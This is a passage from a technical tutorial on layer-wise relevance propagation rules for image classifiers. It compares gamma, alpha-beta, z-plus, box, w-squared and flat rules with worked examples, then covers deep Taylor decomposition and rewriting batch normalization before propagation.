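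Low amplification does not make a heatmap correct. A rule that split relevance equally among all inputs would have an amplification of 1, even though it ignored the weights and activations. Z-plus uses both, but there is another reason to be cautious about its clean-looking maps. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that backward passes that drop negative terms tend to reproduce the input image. They prove that in a network with random weights and one hidden layer, the result approaches the image as the number of neurons grows. A crisp outline of a dog may therefore come partly from the photograph and not from anything the network learned. Zheng and colleagues interpret such maps as showing the input information that the network uses, not as scores for each pixel.

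Using z-plus in every layer also makes the heatmap nearly the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues explain that a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix that can produce only one pattern, whatever relevance enters at the top. On VGG-16, they got almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

### Why convolutional layers are the usual place

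Most of the layers in a classic image classifier are convolutional, so amplification can build up over more layers there than elsewhere in the network. Convolutional filters are also likely to produce nearly balanced neurons. For example, a simple edge detector adds the activations on one side of a boundary and subtracts those on the other. If the activations are 3 and 2.9 and the weights are 1 and −1, the contributions are +3 and −2.9. The same filter runs over many such patches in an almost uniform area, such as a wall or a clear sky. LRP-0 then assigns opposite signs to neighbouring positions, which produces red and blue speckle in the heatmap.

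Samek and colleagues argue that a stack of many convolutional layers is strongly nonlinear, so it is hard to determine whether each pixel helped or hurt. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels together, and favouring positive contributions does this. In the edge detector, z-plus gives all the relevance to the brighter side. This leaves out the contrast with the darker side but still places the relevance in the right part of the image.

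The inputs to these layers also suit the rules, because activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a positive weight always means a positive contribution. This is why the gamma rule can work by changing only the weights. The first convolutional layer is an exception because its inputs are pixel values, which may be negative after the usual preprocessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop their backward pass before it.

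Dense layers near the output need these rules less, because there are only a few such layers and their negative contributions help to separate the classes. For unfamiliar ReLU networks, Samek and colleagues suggest first trying z-plus in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to tune. They acknowledge that it tends to be too unselective on typical image classifiers, but report better results when researchers used relevance to decide which parts of a network to remove, and in a network that answers questions about images.

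### A flexible or a fixed balance of evidence

The gamma rule lets the balance between a neuron's positive and negative contributions affect the result, and alpha-beta does not. One can see this by writing the gamma rule as an alpha-beta rule with a different alpha for each neuron:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{(1+\gamma)P_k}{(1+\gamma)P_k - N_k}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{N_k}{(1+\gamma)P_k - N_k}.$$

With a gamma of 0.25, the nearly balanced neuron has an alpha of 4.41, and the neuron with contributions of +10 and −1 has an alpha of 1.09. When a neuron has little negative evidence, the gamma rule passes little negative relevance to the layer below. A fixed alpha of 2 gives both neurons the same split between positive and negative relevance.

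The difference is largest when the negative contributions are very small. For a neuron with contributions of +10 and −0.01, LRP-0 gives the second input a share of −0.001, and the gamma rule gives it −0.0008. Alpha 2 with beta 1 gives it −1, about a thousand times as much as LRP-0. In a real layer, the negative share still totals −1, but it is usually spread over many inputs.

With alpha 2 and beta 1, the alpha-beta rule matches LRP-0 only when a neuron's positive contributions total twice the size of its negative ones. If the positive share is larger than that, the rule amplifies relevance more than LRP-0 does. It therefore helps at neurons where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, but adds negative relevance at neurons where the negative contributions are very small.

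The amount of blue in an alpha-beta heatmap is a poor measure of how much evidence the network detected against the class. The network determines which contributions are negative, but the user's choice of beta determines how much negative relevance each neuron creates. Samek, Montavon and colleagues liked alpha 2 with beta 1 because it gave sharp, attractive heatmaps and could show evidence against the class. *ECQx* also uses a beta of 1 for convolutional layers, because it includes negative contributions while reducing gradient shattering.

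The advantage of the fixed ratio is that the user knows the amplification in advance, whereas with a gamma of 0.25 it ranges from 1 to almost 9 depending on the neuron. A larger gamma narrows this range but also removes more of the negative evidence.

### Neurons with only positive contributions

The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. If all of them are positive, no input receives the negative share, so with alpha 2 and beta 1 the inputs get twice the neuron's relevance.

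This happens in the network that computes the larger of two numbers, because the neuron for $x_1 + x_2$ has no negative contribution. At the input (1.01, 1), alpha 2 with beta 1 in the lower layer assigns 1.02 to the first number and 0.995 to the second, for a total of 2.015, about twice the output. Such neurons should be rare in trained layers with hundreds of inputs, but an average-pooling layer has only positive weights, so this setting would always double the relevance there. Z-plus and the gamma rule do not have this problem.

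Z-plus can fail when a positive bias activates a neuron that has no positive contributions, because the rule then divides zero by zero. Zhang and colleagues set the shares to zero in this case, so the neuron's relevance disappears.

### Negative logits reverse the signs

Alpha-beta and z-plus also assume that the neuron's output is positive. A ReLU guarantees this in the hidden layers, but a logit can be negative, especially for a class to which the network assigns a low probability. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative logit may invert the signs of the whole heatmap.

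Consider a logit of −2 with contributions of +1 and −3. LRP starts with a relevance of −2, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule in the top layer | Relevance of the +1 input | Relevance of the −3 input |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | +1 | −3 |
| Gamma 0.25 | +1.43 | −3.43 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | −4 | +2 |
| Z-plus | −2 | 0 |

LRP-0 reproduces the contributions. Alpha 2 with beta 1 reverses both signs, and z-plus marks the only supporting input as evidence against the class. A conservation check would not reveal these errors, because every row adds up to −2. The gamma rule gives the right signs here only because gamma is small. At a gamma of 2 its denominator is zero, and above 2 the signs flip.

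Sixt and colleagues encountered this reversal when they randomized the last layer's weights. The z-plus map sometimes kept its pattern but changed its sign, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and used whichever was more similar.

A simple remedy is to start from the logit itself and use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the top layer. The layers below have positive outputs because of their ReLUs, and the relevance they receive then has the right sign.

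Another option is to start from a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, as RelevancePropagation.jl does by default. Z-plus then gives the supporting input +1. But LRP-0 divides by the logit of −2 without a matching −2 in the relevance, so it gives the supporting input −0.5 and the opposing one +1.5. For negative logits, starting from 1 fixes the signs for z-plus and alpha-beta but reverses them for LRP-0 and epsilon, so the starting value and the top-layer rule need to be checked together.

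Biases can cause a similar reversal in hidden layers under the gamma rule. A neuron with contributions of +3 and −4 and a bias of 2 has an output of 1. RelevancePropagation.jl increases a positive bias as it does a positive weight, so with a gamma of 0.25 the contributions' shares are +1.67 and −1.78, and the bias's share is +1.11. If the code leaves out the bias, the denominator is 3.75 − 4 = −0.25, and the shares become −15 and +16. Both signs are then wrong, and the limit of 9 on amplification no longer holds.

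### The generalized gamma rule

The ordinary gamma rule also requires non-negative inputs, because it identifies positive contributions by the sign of their weights. If an input is negative, a positive weight produces a negative contribution, which the rule then strengthens instead of weakening.

For example, two inputs of −1 with weights of −3 and 2.9 produce contributions of +3 and −2.9. With a gamma of 0.25, the ordinary gamma rule leaves the +3 alone and increases the −2.9 to −3.625. The denominator becomes −0.625, and the shares are −4.8 and +5.8. If the rule had increased the +3 instead, the shares would have been +4.41 and −3.41.

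This situation arises with the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Andéol and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, therefore extended the rule to inputs and outputs of either sign. Their formula separates positive and negative activations and weights, and for neurons with a positive or negative input sum it simplifies to

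$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} q_{j'k}} R_k, \qquad q_{jk} = \begin{cases} z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+ & \text{if } z_k > 0 \\ z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^- & \text{if } z_k < 0. \end{cases}$$

The bias again counts as one more contribution in the denominator. The generalized rule strengthens the positive contributions when the neuron's input sum is positive, and the negative contributions when the sum is negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) presents both versions and describes this treatment as symmetrical.

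In the example with two negative inputs, the generalized rule restores the shares of +4.41 and −3.41. It also works for the logit of −2, where a gamma of 0.25 makes the contribution of −3 count as −3.75, and the inputs get +0.73 and −2.73. No value of gamma can reverse the signs of the shares, because the denominator always has the same sign as the input sum and is at least as large in magnitude.

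The two versions give identical results for ordinary ReLU layers with non-negative inputs. Andéol and colleagues applied theirs to a leaky ReLU network, setting gamma to 0.25 in layers 1 to 17 and to 0 in layers 18 to 35. They argue that explanations need the added robustness most in the first layers.

Libraries differ in which version they call "gamma". Zennit's gamma rule is the generalized one, while RelevancePropagation.jl offers the two as separate rules. The same setting can therefore give different heatmaps in the two libraries if a layer has negative inputs or outputs. Zennit's z-plus rule also accepts negative inputs, because it selects positive contributions rather than only positive weights.

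## Rules for the input layer: box, w-squared and flat

LRP-0 and the epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules all multiply weights by activations, so a neuron with an activation of zero gets no relevance. This is reasonable in the hidden layers, where zero is the output of an inactive ReLU and usually means a feature is absent.

A network can learn as much from the dark areas of an image as from the bright ones. For example, the black gaps on the left of a handwritten 3 distinguish it from an 8. But if black is 0 and white is 1, rules that scale relevance by the input value, such as epsilon and gamma, give the pixels in those gaps zero relevance, however much the network relies on them. Inputs can also be negative, especially after normalization, and the ordinary gamma rule then strengthens the wrong contributions. Practitioners therefore usually use the box, w-squared or flat rule for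 the first layer.

### The black-pixel problem in one neuron

A neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and no bias receives two input pixels with values of 0.6 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The contributions are 1.2 and −0.2, so the output is 1. If the neuron's relevance is also 1, LRP-0 assigns 1.2 to the first pixel and −0.2 to the second.

LRP-0 therefore makes the second pixel seem to count slightly against the neuron, even though the pixel's darkness contributes to the neuron's high activation. If the pixel were white, the output would fall from 1 to 0.2. A completely black pixel would increase the output most, but LRP-0 would assign it zero relevance.

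The result also depends on how the pixels are coded. Suppose we normalize them by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25, and adjust the neuron so that it still computes the same function of the image. The pixel values become 0.4 and −1.2, the weights 0.5 and −0.25, and the bias 0.5. The output is still 1, but LRP-0 now assigns 0.2 to the first pixel, 0.3 to the second and 0.5 to the bias. The second pixel's relevance has changed sign and is now larger than the first's, although the image and the neuron's behaviour are the same. Normalization also only moves the black-pixel problem to mid-grey pixels.

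### The three formulas

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, introduced the box and w-squared rules. The box rule requires the lowest and highest values that each input can take, $l_j$ and $h_j$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} \left( x_{j'} w_{j'k} - l_{j'} w_{j'k}^+ - h_{j'} w_{j'k}^- \right)} R_k.$$

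The w-squared rule ignores the input values and splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_{j'} w_{j'k}^2} R_k.$$

The flat rule ignores the weights as well, and gives an equal share to every input that feeds into the neuron:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sum_{j'} 1} R_k.$$

The box formula is easier to understand if we rewrite its numerator as

$$(x_j - l_j)\, w_{jk}^+ + (h_j - x_j)\, |w_{jk}^-|.$$

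This measures how far an input is from its least favourable value, which is black if the weight is positive and white if it is negative. In the example, the first pixel is 0.6 away from black and has a weight of 2, which gives 1.2. The second is 0.8 away from white and has a weight of −1, which gives 0.8. The shares are therefore 0.6 and 0.4.

If we now make the second pixel black, the two numbers become 1.2 and 1, so the black pixel gets 45% of the relevance. The neuron's output rises to 1.2, so if its relevance equals its output, the black pixel gets a relevance of about 0.55.

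| Rule | Shares for pixels 0.6 and 0.2 | Shares for pixels 0.6 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.2, −0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Z-plus | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Box, limits 0 and 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| W-squared | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

None of the three input rules produces negative shares if the inputs stay within the box limits. Their amplification is therefore 1, as with z-plus. A pixel can still receive negative relevance if a neuron above it has negative relevance.

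The box rule also treats edges differently from z-plus, which assigns all of an edge detector's relevance to the bright side. If the detector has weights of 1 and −1 on pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is 0.8. The box rule assigns 0.4 to each pixel, because the output depends as much on the dark pixel being dark as on the bright pixel being bright. When Montavon and colleagues used the box rule in the first layer on a photograph of a volcano, they found relevance on both sides of the outline, and they considered this right for the same reason.

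### Deriving the rules from a Taylor expansion

Montavon and colleagues derived the box, w-squared and z-plus rules from a single procedure, which they called deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function from its value at a reference point, its slope there and the distance from that point. Deep Taylor decomposition uses a root as the reference point, meaning an input at which the function is zero. For an active neuron $k$ with a root $\tilde{x}$, the expansion is

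$$a_k = \sum_j w_{jk} (x_j - \tilde{x}_j).$$

The expansion is exact because an active ReLU neuron is linear. Each term is the relevance of one input, calculated as the input's weight times its distance from the reference value.

In principle, one could expand the whole network in this way. For a photograph of a building, the root might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. But finding a nearby root of a whole network is a slow optimization problem that may not be solvable, and in Montavon and colleagues' experiments much of the relevance disappeared into the part of the expansion that they couldn't assign to single pixels. For one neuron, finding a root takes only a line of algebra. Start at the actual input and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron's output reaches zero:

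$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - t v_j, \qquad t = \frac{z_k}{\sum_{j'} v_{j'} w_{j'k}}.$$

Putting this root into the expansion gives a propagation rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} v_{j'} w_{j'k}} R_k.$$

The direction of the search therefore determines the rule. The table shows the root that each rule implies for the pixels 0.6 and 0.2.

| Rule | Route to the root | Root | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
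| W-squared | The shortest route, in the direction of the weights | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Box | Towards the least favourable corner, (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Z-plus | Shrink only the inputs with positive weights | (0.1, 0.2) | 1, 0 |
| LRP-0 | Shrink all inputs in proportion | (0, 0) | 1.2, −0.2 |
| Gamma 0.25 | As LRP-0, but 25% faster for positive weights | (0.02, 0.05) | 1.15, −0.15 |

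The epsilon rule follows the same route as LRP-0 but stops before the output reaches zero. With an epsilon of 0.25, it stops at (0.12, 0.04), where the neuron's output is still 0.2, equal to the relevance that the stabilizer absorbs.

Montavon and colleagues chose how to search for a root according to which inputs are possible. If an input can be any real number, every root is allowed, and taking the nearest one gives the w-squared rule. If inputs cannot be negative, as in the layers above a ReLU, the nearest root may require a negative activation. Shrinking some of the activations towards zero avoids this and gives the z-plus rule. If inputs have a minimum and a maximum, searching along a straight line from the image to a corner of the permitted range keeps the root within that range and gives the box rule.

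In a deep network, the procedure has to expand a neuron's relevance instead of its activation. In their later tutorial, Montavon and colleagues assume that the relevance is the activation times a positive constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. The constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the rule equally, so it cancels. They argue that $c_k$ is roughly constant because it depends on the neuron's own activation only indirectly, through two nested sums. If the layer uses z-plus, the relevances in the layer below have the same form, and the argument applies again there. The original theory therefore requires z-plus in every layer except the first. Later versions also allow LRP-0, epsilon and gamma in the upper layers, again assuming that $c_k$ barely changes.

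### How much the derivation justifies

Montavon and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, all three of their rules conserve relevance and never make it negative. The proof requires that no bias is positive and, for the box rule, that zero lies within the input limits. These guarantees are fairly weak. The same paper points out that spreading the score evenly over the image, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would also satisfy them.

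Trained networks also tend to have positive biases. If the neuron in the example had a bias of 2, its lowest output within the limits would be 1, so there would be no root there. For large image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues treated a positive bias as an extra input that can absorb relevance. The box formula still works in such cases, but its derivation no longer applies.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to the theory as a whole. They first point out that the range of possible inputs does not single out one root. In the example, the neuron is at zero wherever the second pixel is twice the first. Within the limits of 0 and 1, these roots run from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and the first pixel's share ranges from 1.2 down to 0.2 depending on the root chosen. Choosing the nearest permitted root would not give the box rule here either,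 because the w-squared root is also within the limits and is closer than the box rule's root. Montavon and colleagues searched towards the corner for convenience, since the nearest root within the limits can be difficult to find.

The choice is even wider without the limits. Any split that sums to 1 has a root that produces it, as long as no weight is zero. Alpha 2 with beta 1 gives shares of 2 and −1, which correspond to a root at (−0.4, −0.8), where both pixels would be darker than black. The flat rule's equal split has a root at (0.35, 0.7), which is within the limits, although the rule did not come from this theory.

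Sixt and Landgraf's second objection is that the rules can use roots outside the input's linear region, where a Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is unreliable. They prove that going through the network layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. To test the usual rules, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and compared the gradients at 1,000 random inputs with those at the corresponding roots. LRP-0, gamma, w-squared and z-plus all produced some roots in a different region. Some roots did not change the network's output, so they could not explain it. The network was tiny and untrained, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks, which can have far more regions, to do worse.

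Their third argument is that the method has a problem whether or not the roots move when the input changes slightly. If the roots stay fixed, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, the kind of explanation deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. If the roots move, the result depends on how fast they move. The theory doesn't restrict that rate, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any heatmap.

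The natural defence is to assume a constant multiplier, which replaces the upper layers with a fixed number and so avoids the question of how they would respond at the root. Sixt and Landgraf accept that this assumption could hold locally, but only if the root stays in the same linear region, which none of the rules ensures. This seems right, and it means that deep Taylor decomposition cannot show that a heatmap for a deep network is correct. The theory is still useful for a single neuron, where the expansion is exact and the root shows what each rule compares the input with. LRP-0 compares the image with zero, and the box rule compares it with a point between the image and the least favourable image. Which comparison makes sense depends on what the inputs represent.

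### Box and w-squared on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues also compared the w-squared and box rules by eye. They trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of handwritten digits, to detect whether a digit from 0 to 3 appeared next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Pixel values ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and these were the box limits. Both rules put most of the relevance on the correct digit, and both produced blurred heatmaps. The w-squared heatmaps did not quite line up with the strokes, while the box heatmaps lined up well and covered the whole digit.

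The misalignment is expected, because w-squared ignores pixel values. In a dense first layer like this one, it distributes a neuron's relevance over the pixels in the same proportions for every image. The heatmap changes from image to image only because different hidden neurons are relevant. Older methods that ranked input variables by the absolute size of their weights didn't account for which neurons were relevant to each image, so they gave one ranking for the whole dataset.

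When Montavon and colleagues used epsilon or alpha-beta in every layer instead, including the first, some settings produced negative relevance in the black areas. Black had a value of −0.5 in this experiment, so the product rules treated it as a negative quantity instead of ignoring it. However, Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that these older rules gave sharper heatmaps, put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and reduced a grid pattern that appears in some convolutional networks. The comparisons changed the rules in the hidden layers as well as the input layer, so they don't isolate the effect of the box rule.

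### The flat rule

The flat rule began as a workaround in early applications of LRP to Fisher vector classifiers, which could trace relevance back to local image features, each summarizing a patch of pixels, but not to individual pixels. The researchers therefore spread each feature's relevance evenly over its patch. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) proposed deliberately doing the same in neural networks by replacing the weights of the lowest layer with equal ones. They judged that, for photographs of everyday objects and animals, the coarse heatmaps showed which areas the classifier focused on, while finer heatmaps showed which local details it used, such as hard edges.

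In a convolutional layer, the flat rule divides each neuron's relevance equally over its receptive field, the patch from which it takes input. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border belongs to nine patches and gets a ninth of the relevance of each patch's neurons. In a colour image, this share is the total over the pixel's three colour values. The heatmap is therefore a slightly blurred copy of the relevance in the first hidden layer.

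The flat rule's formula includes neither the pixels nor the weights, so changing how the pixels are coded cannot affect the result. In the earlier example, normalization changed the LRP-0 shares from 1.2 and −0.2 to 0.2 and 0.3, but the flat shares remain 0.5 and 0.5. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe this as invariance to translations of the input, and note that the rule passes on the relevance of the layer above without transforming it further.

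The drawback of the flat rule is that the heatmap doesn't show which pixels within a patch mattered. This matters little with 3 × 3 filters, as in VGG-16, where the choice between flat and box can move a neuron's relevance by only a pixel or two. It matters more when the first layer has large filters. Filters that move several pixels at a time can also create a visible grid. A filter 11 pixels wide that moves 4 pixels at a time covers some pixels three times along each axis and others only twice, so even if every position had the same relevance, some pixels would get nine shares and others only four.

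The flat rule is useless in a dense layer because it gives every input the same relevance, which makes the heatmap uniform. Bach and colleagues suggest w-squared for dense layers instead, because it distinguishes between inputs by their weights. Practitioners most often use flat only in the input layer, although extending it to several lower layers can make the heatmap coarser.

### Matching the rule to the data

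The box and flat rules both suit pixel inputs. The box rule keeps more detail and takes the pixel values into account, while the flat rule needs no settings and is less likely to go wrong.

The main risk with the box rule is using the wrong limits. Zennit recommends 0 and 1 for raw images with values in that range, but networks usually receive normalized images, and the limits then need the same normalization. This generally has to happen separately for each colour channel:

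$$l = \frac{0 - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}, \qquad h = \frac{1 - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Many image classifiers use a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for red, 0.456 and 0.224 for green, and 0.406 and 0.225 for blue. The limits are then −2.12 and 2.25 for red, −2.04 and 2.43 for green, and −1.80 and 2.64 for blue.

Forgetting to normalize the limits along with the pixels can reverse an explanation. In the normalized version of the example, the pixels are 0.4 and −1.2, and the correct limits of −2 and 2 give shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as before normalization. If the limits stay at 0 and 1, the shares become 0.27 and 0.73, and the wrong pixel looks more important. An input outside the limits can also get a negative share. The code would not report an error, and the total relevance would still be correct, so it is worth checking that every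 input lies between its limits.

Limits that are too wide also distort the result. With limits of $-B$ and $B$, the numerator of the box rule is the input's contribution plus $B$ times the absolute value of its weight. As $B$ grows, the second term dominates, and the rule approaches splitting relevance by absolute weight alone, whatever the image. For the pixels 0.6 and 0.2, limits of −10 and 10 give shares of 0.68 and 0.32, close to the two thirds and one third that the weights alone would give.

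The box rule is a poor choice for measurements without natural limits, such as laboratory values rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to Zennit's documentation, w-squared is the most common choice for the first layer when the values are unbounded. The rescaling matters because w-squared depends on each input's units. If one measurement changes from metres to centimetres, its weight must become 100 times smaller to keep the network's output the same, so its squared weight becomes 10,000 times smaller.

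The w-squared rule has a drawback for such data, since it splits a neuron's relevance the same way whether a patient's blood pressure is high or low. After standardization, zero means "average", which is often a meaningful reference. LRP-0 or epsilon in the first layer may be more useful for showing how a patient's unusual values affected the prediction, although average values will get no relevance.

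One-hot inputs represent a category, such as a word, by a 1 in the position for that category and a 0 everywhere else. A zero here means the word is absent, so LRP-0 or epsilon is a better fit. Both give relevance only to the words that are present, whereas the input rules would spread relevance over the rest of the vocabulary. With 10,000 possible words, flat gives each of them 0.01% of the relevance. Under the box rule with limits of 0 and 1, a present word with a weight of 2 gets only 2% if 1,000 absent words each have a weight of −0.1. The least favourable corner is also an impossible input, because it contains all 1,000 of those words in a position that can hold only one. But for a separate yes-or-no input, such as whether a patient has a fever, a "no" may be real evidence for a diagnosis, and the box rule can assign relevance to it.

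## Rewriting batch normalization, skip connections and pooling before propagation

The propagation rules assume a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs. Most modern image classifiers also contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals between layers, and many contain skip connections. A common way to handle both is canonization, which means rewriting the network before the backward pass into an equivalent one made only of layers that the rules handle well. Bermúdez Schettino found no formal definition of this canonical form, but describes it as alternating linear or convolutional layers, ReLUs and pooling layers. VGG-16 without batch normalization already has this form.

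Canonization does not change a network's predictions, but it can change the heatmap, because most LRP rules depend on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

### The same function with two heatmaps

During training, batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, all four numbers are constants, so the layer multiplies each channel by one number, which can be negative, and adds another.

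A neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 1 and −1 has an input sum of −1. A batch normalization layer then multiplies this by −1, so the output is 1, and the ReLU does not change it. If the relevance is also 1 and we apply z-plus layer by layer, the normalization layer's single input contributes +1 and receives all the relevance. In the linear layer, the contributions are 1 and −2, so the first input receives all the relevance.

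We could also multiply the weights by −1 and delete the normalization layer. The fused neuron, with weights −1 and 1, computes the same function, but its contributions are −1 and 2, so z-plus now assigns all the relevance to the second input.

| Rule | Separate layers | Fused layer |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Gamma 0.25, ordinary | −1.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 1.67 |
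| Gamma 0.25, generalized | −0.67, 1.67 | −0.67, 1.67 |
| LRP-0 | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |

(For the separate layers, the table assumes that the normalization layer passes its relevance on unchanged.)

The fused result makes more sense because, while the neuron is active, its output is the second input minus the first, so only the second input raises it. The layer-by-layer version fails for the same reason that z-plus fails on a negative logit. The linear layer's sum is negative, and z-plus assigns relevance to the positive contribution, which lowered the final output.

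LRP-0 gives the same result both ways because it equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Other gradient-based methods, such as saliency maps and integrated gradients, are unaffected for the same reason, and Pahde and colleagues left them out of their canonization experiments. The generalized gamma rule also gives the same result here, because it strengthens whichever contributions have the same sign as the sum, so a change of sign doesn't affect it. Its result can still change if a normalization layer adds a constant.

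Sarpong and Commey write that LRP is "implementation-invariant" (equivalent networks get equal explanations) only for the standard rules on specific architectures. Even this claim seems too strong, since the ordinary gamma rule, which they list among the common rules, violates invariance on a single neuron.

A designer could exploit this weakness. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts with a classifier that has no connection to part of the image and inserts an extra linear layer before the first classification layer. One new neuron sums the activations from the unused part, another computes the negative of that sum, and the next layer adds the two, so they cancel and the output stays the same. But if the used part contributes 2 and the new neurons contribute 50 and −50, z-plus sends 50/52, or 96%, of the relevance to pixels that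 cannot affect the output. On VGG-19, this change moved nearly all the relevance to the unused part. LRP-0 would give the new neurons +25 and −25 for each unit of relevance, and these would cancel at the pixels.

### Fusing normalization with a neighbouring layer

For channel $k$, let $\lambda_k$ be the learned scale divided by the standard deviation, $\mu_k$ the mean and $d_k$ the learned shift. After training, batch normalization computes

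$$\text{BN}(z_k) = \lambda_k (z_k - \mu_k) + d_k.$$

If the normalization follows a linear or convolutional layer, as it does in VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, substituting $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ gives one layer with the parameters

$$w'_{jk} = \lambda_k w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = \lambda_k (b_k - \mu_k) + d_k.$$

If the normalization comes first, it acts on the inputs of the linear layer, and the fused parameters are

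$$w'_{jk} = \lambda_j w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} (d_j - \lambda_j \mu_j).$$

In the second case, the fused network gives wrong values at the edges of an image if the convolution uses zero padding, a border of zeros that lets the filter reach the outermost positions. In the original network, the zeros are added after the normalization and contribute nothing. In the fused network, they are added before it, but the fused bias still includes a correction for every position under the filter, including the padded ones.

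For example, take a one-dimensional filter with three weights of 1, a normalization that only subtracts a mean of 2, and activations of 3 everywhere. At the edge, the original network computes 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The fused layer has a bias of −6 and computes 0 + 3 + 3 − 6 = 0, so the two networks are no longer equivalent.

One remedy is to pad with the value that the normalization maps to zero, $\mu_j - d_j/\lambda_j$. In the example this is 2, and the sum becomes 2 + 3 + 3 − 6 = 2, as it should. However, the padding then contributes to the sum and can absorb relevance. Another remedy is to keep the zeros and use a different bias near the edges, computed from only the weights that lie over real activations. Comparing the outputs of the original and fused networks on a few images can catch mistakes of this kind, which produce no error message.

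Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, derive the fusing formulas for both orders. For normalizations whose constants vary with position, they propose first writing the convolution as a dense layer. This would also solve the padding problem, since every output would have its own bias, but the weight matrix would be enormous for a realistic image. They did not test this proposal.

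The Relation Network, which answers questions about images, needs extra care. The last normalization layer of its image encoder feeds a dense layer that also receives the encoded question, so Pahde and colleagues merge the normalization only into the weights that act on the image features.

### The thresholded ReLU in DenseNets

DenseNets connect each layer in a block to all the later ones. Their layers usually come in the order normalization, ReLU, convolution, so the normalization can't be fused into the convolution that follows it, because the ReLU is between them. It can't be fused into the preceding convolutions either, because they feed several later layers, each with its own normalization.

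Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the normalization and the ReLU. The output of the normalization is zero when its input equals

$$\tau = \mu - \frac{d}{\lambda},$$

so one can cut off the input at $\tau$ first and normalize afterwards:

$$\max(0, \text{BN}(x)) = \text{BN}(T(x)), \qquad T(x) = \begin{cases} \max(x, \tau) & \text{if } \lambda > 0 \\ \min(x, \tau) & \text{if } \lambda < 0. \end{cases}$$

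The normalization now sits directly before the convolution, so the second pair of fusing formulas applies. (In the published definition, the case with a negative multiplier compares $x$ with $-\tau$ instead of $\tau$, which can give the wrong output unless $\tau$ is zero.) The same swap works for the chain at the end of a DenseNet, where average pooling comes between the ReLU and the last layer.

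This rewriting has a side effect that ordinary fusing does not. Suppose the normalization only subtracts a mean of 2, so that $\tau$ is 2, and the input is 1, which is below the threshold. In the original network, the neuron outputs zero and gets no relevance from LRP-0, epsilon, gamma or z-plus. In the rewritten network, it outputs 2, and the next layer's bias cancels the effect. With a positive weight, the neuron now has a positive contribution and can receive relevance, although the feature is absent. If the code passes relevance through the thresholded ReLU unchanged, as it does for ordinary ReLUs, that relevance continues towards the pixels.

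Canonizing a DenseNet can therefore change even an LRP-0 heatmap. LRP-0's equality with gradient times input relied on inactive neurons having no relevance, which is no longer true with the thresholded ReLU. If $\tau$ is negative, the next layer also receives negative inputs, which the ordinary gamma rule handles badly.

### Giving normalization a rule of its own

One can also leave the normalization unfused and treat it as a small layer with one input and a bias. If it subtracts a mean of 3, an input of 4 becomes 1. If the output has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 assigns 4 to the input and −3 to the bias, which produces the same heatmap as fusing. Splitting by absolute size assigns 4/7 to the input and 3/7 to the bias. The simplest choice is to pass all the relevance to the input.

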